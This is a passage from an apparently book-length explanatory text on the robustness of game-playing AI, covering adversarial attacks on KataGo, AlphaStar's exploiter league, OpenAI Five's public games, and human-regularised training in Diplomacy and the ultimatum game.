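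It worked well against the original attacker, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo was limited to 32 visits per move. But when researchers trained the attacker further against the repaired networks, it began winning again. The table gives Wang and colleagues' results for May 2023 and Tseng and colleagues' results for the later networks. The last column compares the attacker's total training compute with KataGo's.

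| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The rising win rates at 4,096 visits show that 17 months of training on rings did not remove the weakness. The attacker that beat the May 2024 network built a bigger and more oblong ring than the original. The rise doesn't mean that the repairs made KataGo weaker, because the researchers trained a different attacker for each network.

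Tseng and colleagues found the *gift attack*, which does not involve rings, by starting from an early version of the attacker that had not yet learned the cyclic strategy. The resulting attacker sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the rules forbid this because it would recreate an earlier board position. The attacker uses the free move to rescue a group that had been dead. KataGo had trained under the rule against repeating positions, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. A human player would not offer the two stones. The gift attack works less well than the cyclic one when KataGo searches more.

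### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues next tried *iterated adversarial training*, the repeated repair that the robot experiments had left untested. They started from the original KataGo network and the original cyclic attacker, and in each of nine rounds they did the following:

1. Train KataGo further, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its win rate stops improving.
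2. Train the attacker further against the new KataGo, until it wins most games or reaches a compute limit.

In each round, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest attacker at 256 visits, and it still beat the attackers from earlier rounds. It rarely reached 100%, even though these attackers play very badly.

The attacker from the ninth round beat the final version of KataGo in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training the attacker took 26% as much compute as training KataGo. Like all the attackers in the series, it captured a ring of stones, but it preferred rings with a very small group inside. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against, but training KataGo against one variant did not fully protect it from the next.

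The attackers from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the networks they had trained on, but the ninth attacker also beat those networks, even when the networks used a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three earlier attackers had got stuck in training. A developer who had stopped after round eight could have wrongly believed that the defence had worked.

They also trained a fresh attacker that had not trained against any of the intermediate networks. It found another form of the ring and won 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of KataGo's compute. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and further training did not help. A second fresh attacker won 91% at 512 visits and also failed at high search. The original attacker had improved quickly against the original KataGo as its search increased, so the nine rounds made KataGo substantially harder to attack at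 high search.

The repair made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. In games at 4,096 visits each, the original version beat the final one 66% of the time, a gap of about 115 Elo points. That is less than the 150 to 250 points gained by doubling the program's speed, according to an estimate on KataGo's training site.

### A transformer in place of a convolutional network

KataGo's network at the time was *convolutional*, meaning that most of its layers combined information only from neighbouring points. It needed many layers to relate distant points, such as those on opposite sides of a ring that spans much of the board. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a *transformer*, a type of network that can relate any two points directly.

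A transformer-based Go program was trained from scratch by self-play for 563 GPU-days. It was weaker than KataGo for the same amount of search, but its estimated strength reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. A retrained cyclic attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

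The other attacks used a small share of the compute spent training their targets, but this attacker's total training took more than four times as much compute as the transformer's. Most of that was the original training against KataGo, though the retraining alone took about 400 GPU-days. The experiment therefore shows that the transformer has the weakness, but gives little indication of how much compute someone would need to find it from scratch.

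### What the defences achieved

In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to beat them. Tseng and colleagues think that training against enough attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully, and that the main obstacle is the compute needed to find them.

The defences also made new attacks harder. Against the original KataGo, one attacker won 97% of games at 4,096 visits and most games even at ten million. No later attacker did as well against a repaired version.

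But an attacker can update an earlier attack after each repair instead of starting again. The attack that beat the May 2024 network took 3,671 GPU-days in all, of which 3,378 had gone into the attack on the May 2023 network. Updating it took about 290 GPU-days, or 0.7% of the compute that had gone into KataGo by then. That figure excludes any compute the researchers used on failed attempts, but it suggests that a determined attacker could keep up with a developer who publishes each new version.

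None of the defended programs met the standard that Tseng and colleagues call *human robustness*. A program fails this standard if a person of ordinary skill could take over at certain moments, play a few moves and, without hindsight, reliably get a much better result. An amateur who took over from KataGo in time could capture the group inside the ring, or decline to give away the two stones. By this standard, KataGo's losses are worse than those of the poker programs, whose errors are often too subtle for a person to correct.

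### Why rings are hard to learn

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this weakness. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and way of playing may stop exploring and settle on a method of judging groups that works in its own games but fails badly on rings. Wu likewise says that rings are very rare in the training data. This explanation fits the success of the hand-made positions, after which KataGo correctly judged most of the rings in its training.

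Another experiment suggests self-play is not the whole cause. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained a convolutional network on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. The cyclic attack still succeeded against it 70% of the time, measured on 24 of the attacker's recorded games. Rings are presumably rare in human games too, so rarity could explain both results. A more varied set of opponents would help only if some of them built rings.

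Ju and colleagues also found that a network alternating convolutional and transformer layers cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. They tested it only on existing games, though, and every defence in Go has looked good against an existing attack. The all-transformer program lost to a retrained attacker, so convolution can't be the only cause of the weakness. The program even misjudged rings on an 11-by-11 board, where distances are short.

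The third explanation is that the networks never form a general concept of a ring. Wu gives an example of a shortcut they may learn instead. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, that the opponent can't fill. To tell whether an eye is real, a player can look at the four points diagonally next to it. If the opponent holds two or more, the eye is usually false. This rule works for ordinary groups but fails for some that loop back on themselves. People also misjudge these groups at first, but usually understand the exception after an explanation and a few examples.

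The nine-round experiment is the best evidence for this view. Rings were no longer rare in KataGo's training, since 18% of its games were against an attacker that built them, yet changing the stones inside the ring was still enough to beat it. Such changes would not have mattered to a program with a general concept of the ring. But the result also fits Wu's other point, that there are an enormous number of possible combinations. Rings vary in size, and the groups inside and around them vary in their liberties and eyes, so a network that learns case by case would need examples of far more combinations than nine attackers supplied.

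Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the error inside the network by comparing two positions that differed only by a single stone, which broke the ring. The network's activity was similar for both positions up to its 25th layer, then differed strongly in a few places in the 26th. Training on hand-made positions had changed the activity in those same places in much the same way as breaking the ring did. The repair therefore seems to act on a small part of the network, but this doesn't show whether the network has learned a general rule or a list of cases.

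A clearer test would be to train a strong Go program with population training, or with the method behind the Stratego program DeepNash, and then attack it. Tseng and colleagues suggest both methods as possible ways to make a program robust.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has continued to improve through self-play on volunteers' computers, with more than 95 million training games by July 2026. Its training site lists a much larger network, released in April 2026, as the strongest so far. The site's ratings come entirely from games between KataGo networks, so they would not reveal a weakness that all the networks share.

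In the summer of 2026 KataGo also released a network design based on transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells analysis of Go games, reports that the new design misreads complicated fights less often. The experiments with transformers give some reason to expect fewer mistakes with rings, but not to expect none. The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so the win rates they reported may not hold against these later networks.

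According to Wu, KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but the underlying problem remains unsolved. The network still fails when a ring is large enough and has the right combination of complications.

Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo in a public match in July 2026, apparently without using any such weakness. He won 2–1 with a handicap of two extra stones, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. The handicap was worth about 18 points, and Shin tried to protect it by avoiding fights. KataGo had only 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of the second game. By contrast, Pelrine, an amateur, had used the cyclic attack to beat an earlier version of KataGo after giving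 it a nine-stone handicap.

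## StarCraft and Dota programs against thousands of players

Researchers found KataGo's weakness by training a second program to look for it. DeepMind built a similar search into the training of AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar trained in a *league* with other programs, some of which were trained only to find weaknesses. OpenAI Five, a program for the game Dota 2, had no such opponents and relied on self-play. In 2019 both programs played the public. AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked players, and OpenAI Five won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games. But these results came mostly from games against people who had little or no experience of the program. One team worked out a method against OpenAI Five and beat it ten times in a row.

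### Human games as a starting point

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units. Players see only what is near their own units, and AlphaStar has about 10^26 possible actions at each step.

Self-play from scratch works badly in StarCraft II, and Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain why in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. For example, if a policy that has learned to fight well with ground units tries building aircraft, it will use them clumsily and lose more often, so training pushes it back to ground units. It would have to hit on a precise sequence of thousands of actions to find a good air strategy by chance.

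The researchers therefore started from human play. They trained a network to predict players' actions in 971,000 recorded games by the top 22% of players. After further training on 16,000 games won by very strong players, this *imitation policy* was already better than 84% of ranked players. Reinforcement learning started from this policy and penalized agents when their action probabilities moved away from it. The main agents also sometimes earned extra reward for copying the opening and choice of units from a randomly selected human game.

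The penalty keeps the whole league close to strategies that people use, which suits a program that will play against people. It also makes the league less likely to find weaknesses that only very strange play would expose, such as the simulated runner's tendency to fall over when its opponent lay down.

### How the league works

The league trains twelve agents at once. Each race has one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters, and all of them start from the imitation policy.

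1. A *main agent* learns to beat everyone. It plays 35% of its games against the current main agents and 50% against all the frozen players stored in the league. The other 15% are against past main exploiters and older main agents that it can no longer beat. The league regularly stores a frozen copy of each main agent.
2. A *main exploiter* learns to beat the current main agents. If it wins too rarely to learn much, it practises on their older versions, as the attacker in the Go experiments did.
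3. When a main exploiter beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, the league stores a frozen copy. It then resets the exploiter to the imitation policy, so that the next search starts afresh.
4. A *league exploiter* trains against all the frozen players, looking for strategies that none of them can beat. The league stores copies of it under a similar rule, and resets it a quarter of the time.
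5. The main agents meet the stored exploiters and learn to beat them.

Exploiters don't have to be good all-round players. Vinyals and colleagues found around 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among the main agents.

The league picks a frozen opponent with probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, where x is the agent's win rate against that opponent and p is a positive constant. Ordinary fictitious play would choose equally among all past opponents, and so waste many games on those the agent always beats. For exploiters and struggling main agents, the league can use x(1 − x), which favours opponents about as strong as the agent. The table shows the effect for an agent with three possible opponents.

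| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Equal choice | (1 − x)^p with p = 1 | (1 − x)^p with p = 2 | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 7% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 36% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 57% | 71% | 32% |

As p grows, nearly all the games are against the hardest opponent, and training approaches the max-min objective over the players in the league. The full league stored almost 900 players, so if opponents were instead chosen with equal probability, a main agent could keep losing to an exploiter that beats it with one rare trick, with almost no effect on its average result.

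### What exploiters and human games added

Vinyals and colleagues measured each component's effect with shorter training runs on one map, using only the Protoss race. They rated the agents against a fixed set of test opponents, on a scale where a program that never acts scores 0 and the game's built-in "Very Easy" program scores 418. From the third row on, each row adds one component to the row above.

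| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human games | 149 |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| Adding the penalty for moving away from the imitation policy | 1,400 |
| Adding rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |
| Adding main exploiters | 1,693 |
| Adding league exploiters | 1,824 |

Keeping agents close to human play during reinforcement learning added 520 points, and the two kinds of exploiter added 284. The test set included agents trained to follow 17 hand-picked strategies, such as an early rush with cannons, but also 40 agents from the full league, half of them league exploiters. A league with exploiters is likely to have practised against similar agents, so the test probably overstates the exploiters' benefit somewhat.

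An agent can also have a high rating even if it has become worse at beating its past versions. Self-play against only the latest agents reached a rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 for a mixture of self-play and past opponents. But its average win rate against its hardest past version was 46%, compared with about 70% for the mixture.

In the full 44-day training run, the main agents' results against the hand-picked strategies improved, while the main exploiters' overall performance declined. Both trends suggest that the main agents were becoming harder to exploit. But the exploiters had limited time for each attempt, and an outsider with a frozen copy of AlphaStar could train an attacker for much longer.

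### AlphaStar against professionals and the public

In December 2018 an early version of AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. TLO normally plays Zerg but had to play Protoss, the only race this version could play. AlphaStar could also see all the visible parts of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the post that announced the results, the professionals faced a different agent in every game, drawn from a mixture of league agents. They therefore could not use one game to study the next opponent.

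MaNa won a live game in January 2019 against a new prototype that had to use a camera and had trained for only seven days. DeepMind's internal ratings put this prototype well above MaNa. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report on a StarCraft community site, credits the win to MaNa's careful scouting and strong army of Immortals, which are heavy ground units. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* adds that MaNa exploited the prototype's blatant failure to manage its units sensibly. One reader who watched the replay thought AlphaStar was ahead until MaNa began raiding its base with a flying transport. AlphaStar never split its army to trap the transport.

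The game shows that the early league had not prepared this agent for a fairly ordinary human tactic. One game isn't enough to tell whether the agent lost because of the camera, its shorter training or MaNa's experience from the earlier match.

The final version had a camera and tighter speed limits, and it trained against the full set of exploiters. It played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's public matchmaking system. Each of the three main agents played 30 rated games after training. Their ratings were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg, all within Grandmaster, the top league. About 90,000 players were ranked on the European server at the time. AlphaStar was still not clearly better than professionals. The researchers' rating formula gave TLO, a professional, 6,334 when they checked it on TLO's last 200 games.

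Vinyals and colleagues say that these games do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is under repeated play. They wanted opponents to play as usual. In an earlier round of testing, players had identified the accounts, so the round ended while the ratings were still rising. For the final round, the researchers spread the games over several accounts. In DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post (2019), MaNa said he could still spot some of the program's weaknesses.

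### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each defend a base, and a team wins by destroying the Ancient, a building in the other team's base. Each player controls one powerful character, called a *hero*. Weak computer-controlled soldiers, called *creeps*, continually march from each base towards the other along three lanes.

In August 2017, OpenAI's program for one-on-one Dota games beat several top professionals, including one by ten games to nil. OpenAI then let visitors to a tournament try to beat it by any means. *More on Dota 2* (OpenAI, 2017) reports that they found three kinds of exploit in over 1,000 games. In the strangest, players lured the program's creeps into chasing them around the map until the program's defensive tower fell. A professional had also won a game by buying a magic wand unusually early, which no training opponent had done. OpenAI added that purchase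 to training.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) applied the same basic method to the five-player game on a much larger scale. Copies of one network controlled all five heroes, and training subtracted the other team's reward from each team's own, which made the game zero-sum. OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past versions. Each past version had a score that fell whenever the current version beat it, and versions with higher scores were more likely to be picked. As in AlphaStar's league, opponents that had become too easy gradually dropped out. Unlike AlphaStar, OpenAI Five had no exploiters and did not learn from human games.

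To prepare OpenAI Five for unfamiliar human strategies, its developers randomised the heroes, their starting strength and the items they carried. But a script bought the items. OpenAI Five could face unusual items in training, but it never faced an opponent that had chosen its items to suit a plan, as human players could.

The table shows its results against strong teams. Both sides could use only a small pool of heroes, which by the end was 17 of the game's 117.

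| Date | Opponent | Games won and lost by OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2–1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | Pain Gaming and a team of Chinese veterans | 0–2 |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2–0 |

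OpenAI Five's loss on 5 August came in a game where the audience had deliberately picked bad heroes for it (OpenAI, 2018). After the August defeats, OpenAI mostly trained the system for longer. By April it had played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota, and it won 99.9% of games against its August version (OpenAI, 2019).

### Four days against the internet

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against OpenAI Five in an event called Arena, to test whether people could exploit it. OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and lost 42 of them, to 29 different teams. Its 99.4% win rate counts as wins 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, some of them before play had really begun. Without those games, its win rate was 99.0%.

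GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that people first beat OpenAI Five after 459 games. The players who won a game had an average rating of 6,500, above the 5,000 that OpenAI put at about the 95th percentile. So OpenAI Five rarely lost to ordinary players, though thousands of them played against it.

One team won ten games. The other 28 winning teams shared the remaining 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won only once. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how the team with ten straight wins did it:

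- Its players avoided team fights and spread out to attack buildings in different lanes, a tactic known as *split-pushing*.
- They killed OpenAI Five's creeps before these could reach their base. Buildings are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so OpenAI Five could not finish the game.
- They used invisibility, which OpenAI Five handled badly, to escape ambushes and to attack buildings before running away.
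- They bought items that do extra damage to buildings, and destroyed the Ancient quickly once it was exposed. OpenAI Five was slow to come back and defend it.

These tactics are ordinary, but self-play had probably produced few opponents that combined them, because OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group fights. Berner and colleagues report that early versions fell far behind when the other team avoided fighting. At one stage the agents moved as a group of five in a single lane, and the developers began penalising heroes for leaving randomly assigned lanes.

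Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that beats hand-written game programs. This seems fair, because players shared weaknesses on Reddit and Discord throughout the event, yet only one team used them to win many games in a row. In Go, by contrast, an amateur could learn the cyclic attack and win with it reliably. Brockman also conceded that more training would not fix the scripted parts of OpenAI Five, though the program could learn to deal with invisibility.

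### Opponents who come back

The average Arena team played only 2.3 games, so the overall win rate is weak evidence of how OpenAI Five does against opponents who keep looking for a weakness. The most successful team won ten games in a row. A team with an even chance in each game would do that only about once in a thousand tries, so this team was probably the favourite by the time its streak began. Leaving out its ten wins raises OpenAI Five's overall win rate only from 99.4% to 99.6%.

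Johan "N0tail" Sundstein, a member of OG, made a similar point after losing to OpenAI Five. In an interview quoted in a machine-learning researcher's blog post on the match (Irpan, 2019), he expected OG to win at least one of five further games, and to win very reliably if they could play 50. He thought OpenAI Five had exploitable flaws in how it handled what each side could see.

Nobody tested this prediction, because no professional team in the table played more than four games in one series. The short series give mixed evidence. Team Secret lost its first game in 17 minutes and then won two, but OG lost its second game in 21 minutes after lasting 38 minutes in the first. Even professionals may need more than a few games to find a weakness and practise using it.

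The closest comparison to N0tail's 50 games is the Generals.io program's 189–67 win over one of that game's two strongest players. Self-play can therefore produce a program that stays ahead of an expert over a long series, at least in a simpler strategy game. It is unclear from the score whether the expert was catching up by the end.

### Cheaper and more varied leagues

AlphaStar's league used 384 of Google's specialised AI chips for 44 days, which few developers can afford. *Minimax Exploiter* (Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues, 2024) reports that Tencent's TLeague got comparable results in 57 days with 144 graphics chips and a much smaller network. A remaining bottleneck is that exploiters take longer to find a winning strategy as the main agent improves.

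Bairamian and colleagues speed this up by letting the exploiter use the main agent's own judgement. An ordinary exploiter may learn only at the end of a game whether its moves were any good. Theirs receives, after each move,

game reward − α × (main agent's estimate of its own prospects)

where α is a small constant. A move that worsens the main agent's estimate therefore earns more at once. In noughts and crosses and in Connect 4, this exploiter learned much faster than an ordinary one. The opponent in Connect 4 looked only three moves ahead, so its estimates were often wrong. An agent that learned from those estimates alone failed, but the mixture with the real result still worked.

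The shortcut should help most with weaknesses where the main agent's estimated chance of winning falls once it is in trouble. It would help much less with a blind spot like KataGo's, because an exploiter gets no extra reward for its progress while that estimate stays high.

More varied exploiters can also improve a league. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* gives each exploiter a specific goal, and reports that such exploiters are much better than AlphaStar's at finding weaknesses. It also trains agents to model what their current opponent is doing and respond to it. AlphaStar's league prepared its agents for many possible opponents, but playing a person who returns with a new plan may require a program that also adapts during the game.

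## Diplomacy and Overcooked with human players

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five had to beat their human opponents. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for one map but make little progress unless they help each other. In the cooking game Overcooked, two players share a single score. The minimax guarantee covers neither game, because Diplomacy has more than two players and Overcooked has no opponent. Self-play trains policies that do very well with copies of themselves, but when these policies played with people, they did worse in both games than policies that had learned from human play.

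### A split that people refuse

In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer offers a responder a share of some money. If the responder accepts, they split the money that way; otherwise, neither gets anything. Suppose they have $10 to divide and the smallest possible offer is $1. A responder who cares only about money accepts $1, and a proposer who expects this offers $1 and keeps $9. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

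The game has other equilibria. In one, the responder refuses anything below $5 and the proposer offers $5. A proposer who offered less would get nothing, and a responder who lowered the minimum would gain nothing, because the offer would still be $5. But if the proposer from the first equilibrium meets the responder from this one, both get nothing, because policies from different equilibria can do badly together, as in Chicken.

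People are closer to the second equilibrium. In experiments across many cultures, proposers tend to offer 40% to 50%, and about half of responders reject offers below 20%, according to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026). The acceptance rates in the table below are averages over several experimental conditions in *Moral Emotions and Social Economic Games in Paranoia*, a psychological study, so the exact figures are only illustrative.

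| Offer | People who accept | Proposer's average if the responder accepts anything | Proposer's average with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 27% | $9 | $2.46 |
| $2 | 38% | $8 | $3.06 |
| $3 | 58% | $7 | $4.08 |
| $4 | 81% | $6 | $4.88 |
| $5 | 99% | $5 | $4.94 |

Of the five offers, $1 earns the most against a responder who accepts anything but the least with people, half as much as an even split.

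Self-play can end in offers higher than $1. In *Decoding fairness* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), two learning agents played the game with each other and eventually settled into either fair or stingy play. Fair play was common when the agents gave weight to both past experience and future rewards. The result therefore depended on the learning algorithm's settings, which a developer can't use to predict what human responders will accept.

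Training against a hostile responder would fail in a different way. A responder who only wanted to hurt the proposer would reject every offer, so every offer would have a worst-case payoff of zero and the max-min objective would rank them all equally.

### Self-play in Diplomacy

Each Diplomacy player controls one of seven European powers and tries to capture a majority of the map's 34 supply centres. Everyone writes orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. A unit can hold, move, carry another unit across water, or support the attack or defence of another unit, even one belonging to another player. In the *no-press* version, which all the programs below play, players cannot send messages. People still communicate through their orders, for example by supporting someone's unit to propose an alliance or ordering units to Switzerland to propose a draw.

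When a game ends in a draw, the usual scoring for these programs divides the points in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres each player holds. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score 66%, 23% and 11%. An average player scores one seventh, or 14.3%.

In Diplomacy, a support order works only if it exactly matches the move it is meant to help. Suppose two players want to attack a third. Either one can attack while the other supports, and either arrangement is stable once both players expect it. A newcomer who expects the other arrangement may support an attack that never comes.

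Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained a network called DipNet to imitate players in more than 150,000 human games, then trained a copy further by self-play. One self-play agent among six imitation agents won 14.0% of games, while one imitation agent among six self-play agents won 6.2%. Self-play did not improve DipNet's rating in a mixed tournament, as *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) also notes. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe the self-play agent as worse than DipNet when playing among agents that imitate people. The 14.0% win rate doesn't clearly show this, because it is about an equal share for one of seven players.

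The agents' cooperation changed more clearly. Paquette and colleagues found that support for another player's unit made the difference between success and failure 10.2% of the time for the imitation agents and 5.3% for the self-play agents, although the self-play agents gave such support more often.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) provide stronger evidence in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*. They trained a program called DORA by self-play, without any human games, and first tested the method on a two-player version of Diplomacy with the same map and rules but only France and Austria. DORA averaged 87% over 26 games against top players of this version, or 78% after a correction for luck, even though the players could practise against it without limit beforehand. But an attacker trained against the frozen program won 90% of games, or 86% when DORA searched for extra moves during play.

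In seven-player Diplomacy, the researchers put one copy of an agent among six copies of another. SearchBot imitates people and improves on their moves by looking one turn ahead. The human-started agent was trained much like DORA, but it began from networks trained on human games and kept using the human-trained network to suggest moves during training.

| Single agent | Score among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six human-started agents |
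|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | 3.2% or 7.5% (separate training runs) | 2.2% |
| Human-started agent | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

DORA scored less than an equal share among SearchBots. A lone SearchBot did far worse among DORAs, so lack of skill can't fully explain DORA's low score. DORAs from two separate training runs also did badly when they played each other, though they had learned by the same method. Bakhtin and colleagues (2021) conclude that each run probably reached its own equilibrium, incompatible with how outsiders play. The human-started agent did no better among DORAs than DORAs from other runs did, but it scored more than three times as much as DORA among SearchBots.

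Self-play worked for Pluribus in six-player poker, where players rarely need each other's help. In Diplomacy, developers who want a program to play with people have to steer training towards an equilibrium that people use.

### Staying close to human play

*Human-regularised training* does this by changing what the policy maximises. The developer first trains an *anchor policy* τ to imitate people. The player's policy π then maximises

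expected score − λ × D(π, τ)

where D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the sum over all actions a of π(a) × log(π(a)/τ(a)). It is zero when the two policies are identical and large when π often chooses actions that people rarely choose. If people offer $1 in a tenth of ultimatum games, for instance, a policy that always offers $1 has a divergence of log 10, or about 2.3.

If the other players' policies are fixed and action a has an expected score of u(a), the best choice is to play a with probability proportional to

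τ(a) × exp(u(a)/λ)

The policy copies people when λ is large, because the exponential hardly varies, and nearly always takes the action with the highest expected score when λ is small. This formula adds human habits to the quantal response formula from the patrol experiments and reverses the role of λ, since a large λ in those experiments meant a more rational player.

The ultimatum game shows how λ affects a prediction. Suppose the proposer models the responder with this formula, using the acceptance rates above as τ and payoffs in dollars. The proposer then makes the offer that has the highest expected payoff under this model.

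| Modelled responder's λ | Predicted acceptance of $1 | Proposer's best offer | Predicted average | Actual average with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 27% | $5 | $4.94 | $4.94 |
| 10 | 29% | $4 | $5.20 | $4.88 |
| 1 | 51% | $3 | $6.76 | $4.08 |
| 0.1 | Almost 100% | $1 | $9.00 | $2.46 |

When λ is small, the responder loses its human habits and the proposer returns to the $1 equilibrium. The same drift occurs in real training. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), policies trained with λ at 0 or 0.01 moved far from the human imitation policy, while those trained with larger values stayed close to it.

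A large λ is the right choice in this table only because the imitation is exact. In complex games, imitation policies play worse than the people they imitate. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) give the example of a chess network that learned from players rated 1900 to 1999 but appears to play below their level. People plan ahead, so adding a little planning to an imitation policy can make it both stronger and more human. Adding a search that stayed close to the network's choices raised its accuracy at predicting such players' moves from 53.2% to 54.3%. In chess and Go, some versions of this search beat the plain imitation network in more than 90% of games and still predicted human moves better than it did.

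AlphaStar had a similar penalty, which mainly helped it find good strategies. Jacob and colleagues instead wanted programs that fit in with people. They mention self-driving cars, which have to follow human conventions at a four-way stop. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) applies the idea to driving. Its policies train by self-play for 20 billion steps, with a penalty for acting differently from a model that imitates human drivers.

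### Why Diplodocus uses a range of λ

Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) used human-regularised self-play to train a Diplomacy program called Diplodocus. On each turn, it considers up to 30 likely actions for every player and simulates many rounds of choices among them. In each round, every simulated player draws a λ at random and chooses an action using a version of the formula above. Diplodocus then picks its own action using the lowest λ in the range. Its simulation therefore models the other players as acting roughly like people, while its own action is chosen for the highest score. On the first turn, it instead uses larger values of λ so that its openings are more varied and human.

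The range of λ represents uncertainty about how much each of the other players follows habit. It also gives large mistakes a higher probability than a single λ would. Suppose that habit alone would lead people to choose each of two orders equally often, that one order is worse, and that scores run from 0 to 1. A player whose λ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.01 chooses the worse order 19% of the time if it lowers the score by 0.05, and 6% of the time if it lowers the score by 0.2. A single λ of about 0.035 gives the same 19% for the small mistake but only 0.3% for the large one.

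The researchers trained two versions, Diplodocus-High with λ values of 0.1 and 0.01, and Diplodocus-Low with 0.1 and 0.0001. In games among a mixed population of bots, the two versions scored 28% and 29%, DORA scored 13%, and a program that had started from human play but trained without the penalty scored 15%. The standard error was about one percentage point. Starting from human play was not enough on its own, because that program's play drifted away from human play during training.

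### The tournament with people

For the main test, Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) organised 200 games, each with one program and six people. The 62 participants ranged from beginners to experts. They knew that one player in each game was a program, but not which one, and they earned an hourly wage instead of prizes to discourage collusion. Four programs played 50 games each, including BRBot, which had trained as a best response to the imitation policy. The ranks are based on Elo ratings among the 43 people and programs that played at least five games.

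| Program | Other players in training | Average score | Standard error | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Players with a range of λ | 27% | 4 points | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Players with a wider range of λ | 26% | 4 points | 3 |
| BRBot | The imitation policy | 23% | 4 points | 6 |
| DORA | Copies of itself | 13% | 3 points | 32 |

The gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck. But the evidence that Diplodocus plays better than the best people is weak. The person in second place averaged 25% over 13 games, and two people who played only one or two games averaged more than either version of Diplodocus. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games earlier than planned.

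The tournament does not clearly show whether Diplodocus is better than BRBot either, but BRBot scored only 18% in the games among bots. The imitation policy blunders more than people do, and a best response to it can learn to rely on those blunders. The restricted Nash response in poker limits this problem by assuming that the opponent follows the model only some of the time. Diplodocus's training similarly accounts for players who are stronger than the imitation policy.

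Three experts also reviewed tournament games without knowing which program was which. All three judged one of the Diplodocus versions the strongest and chose one of them as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

### When a partner makes a mistake

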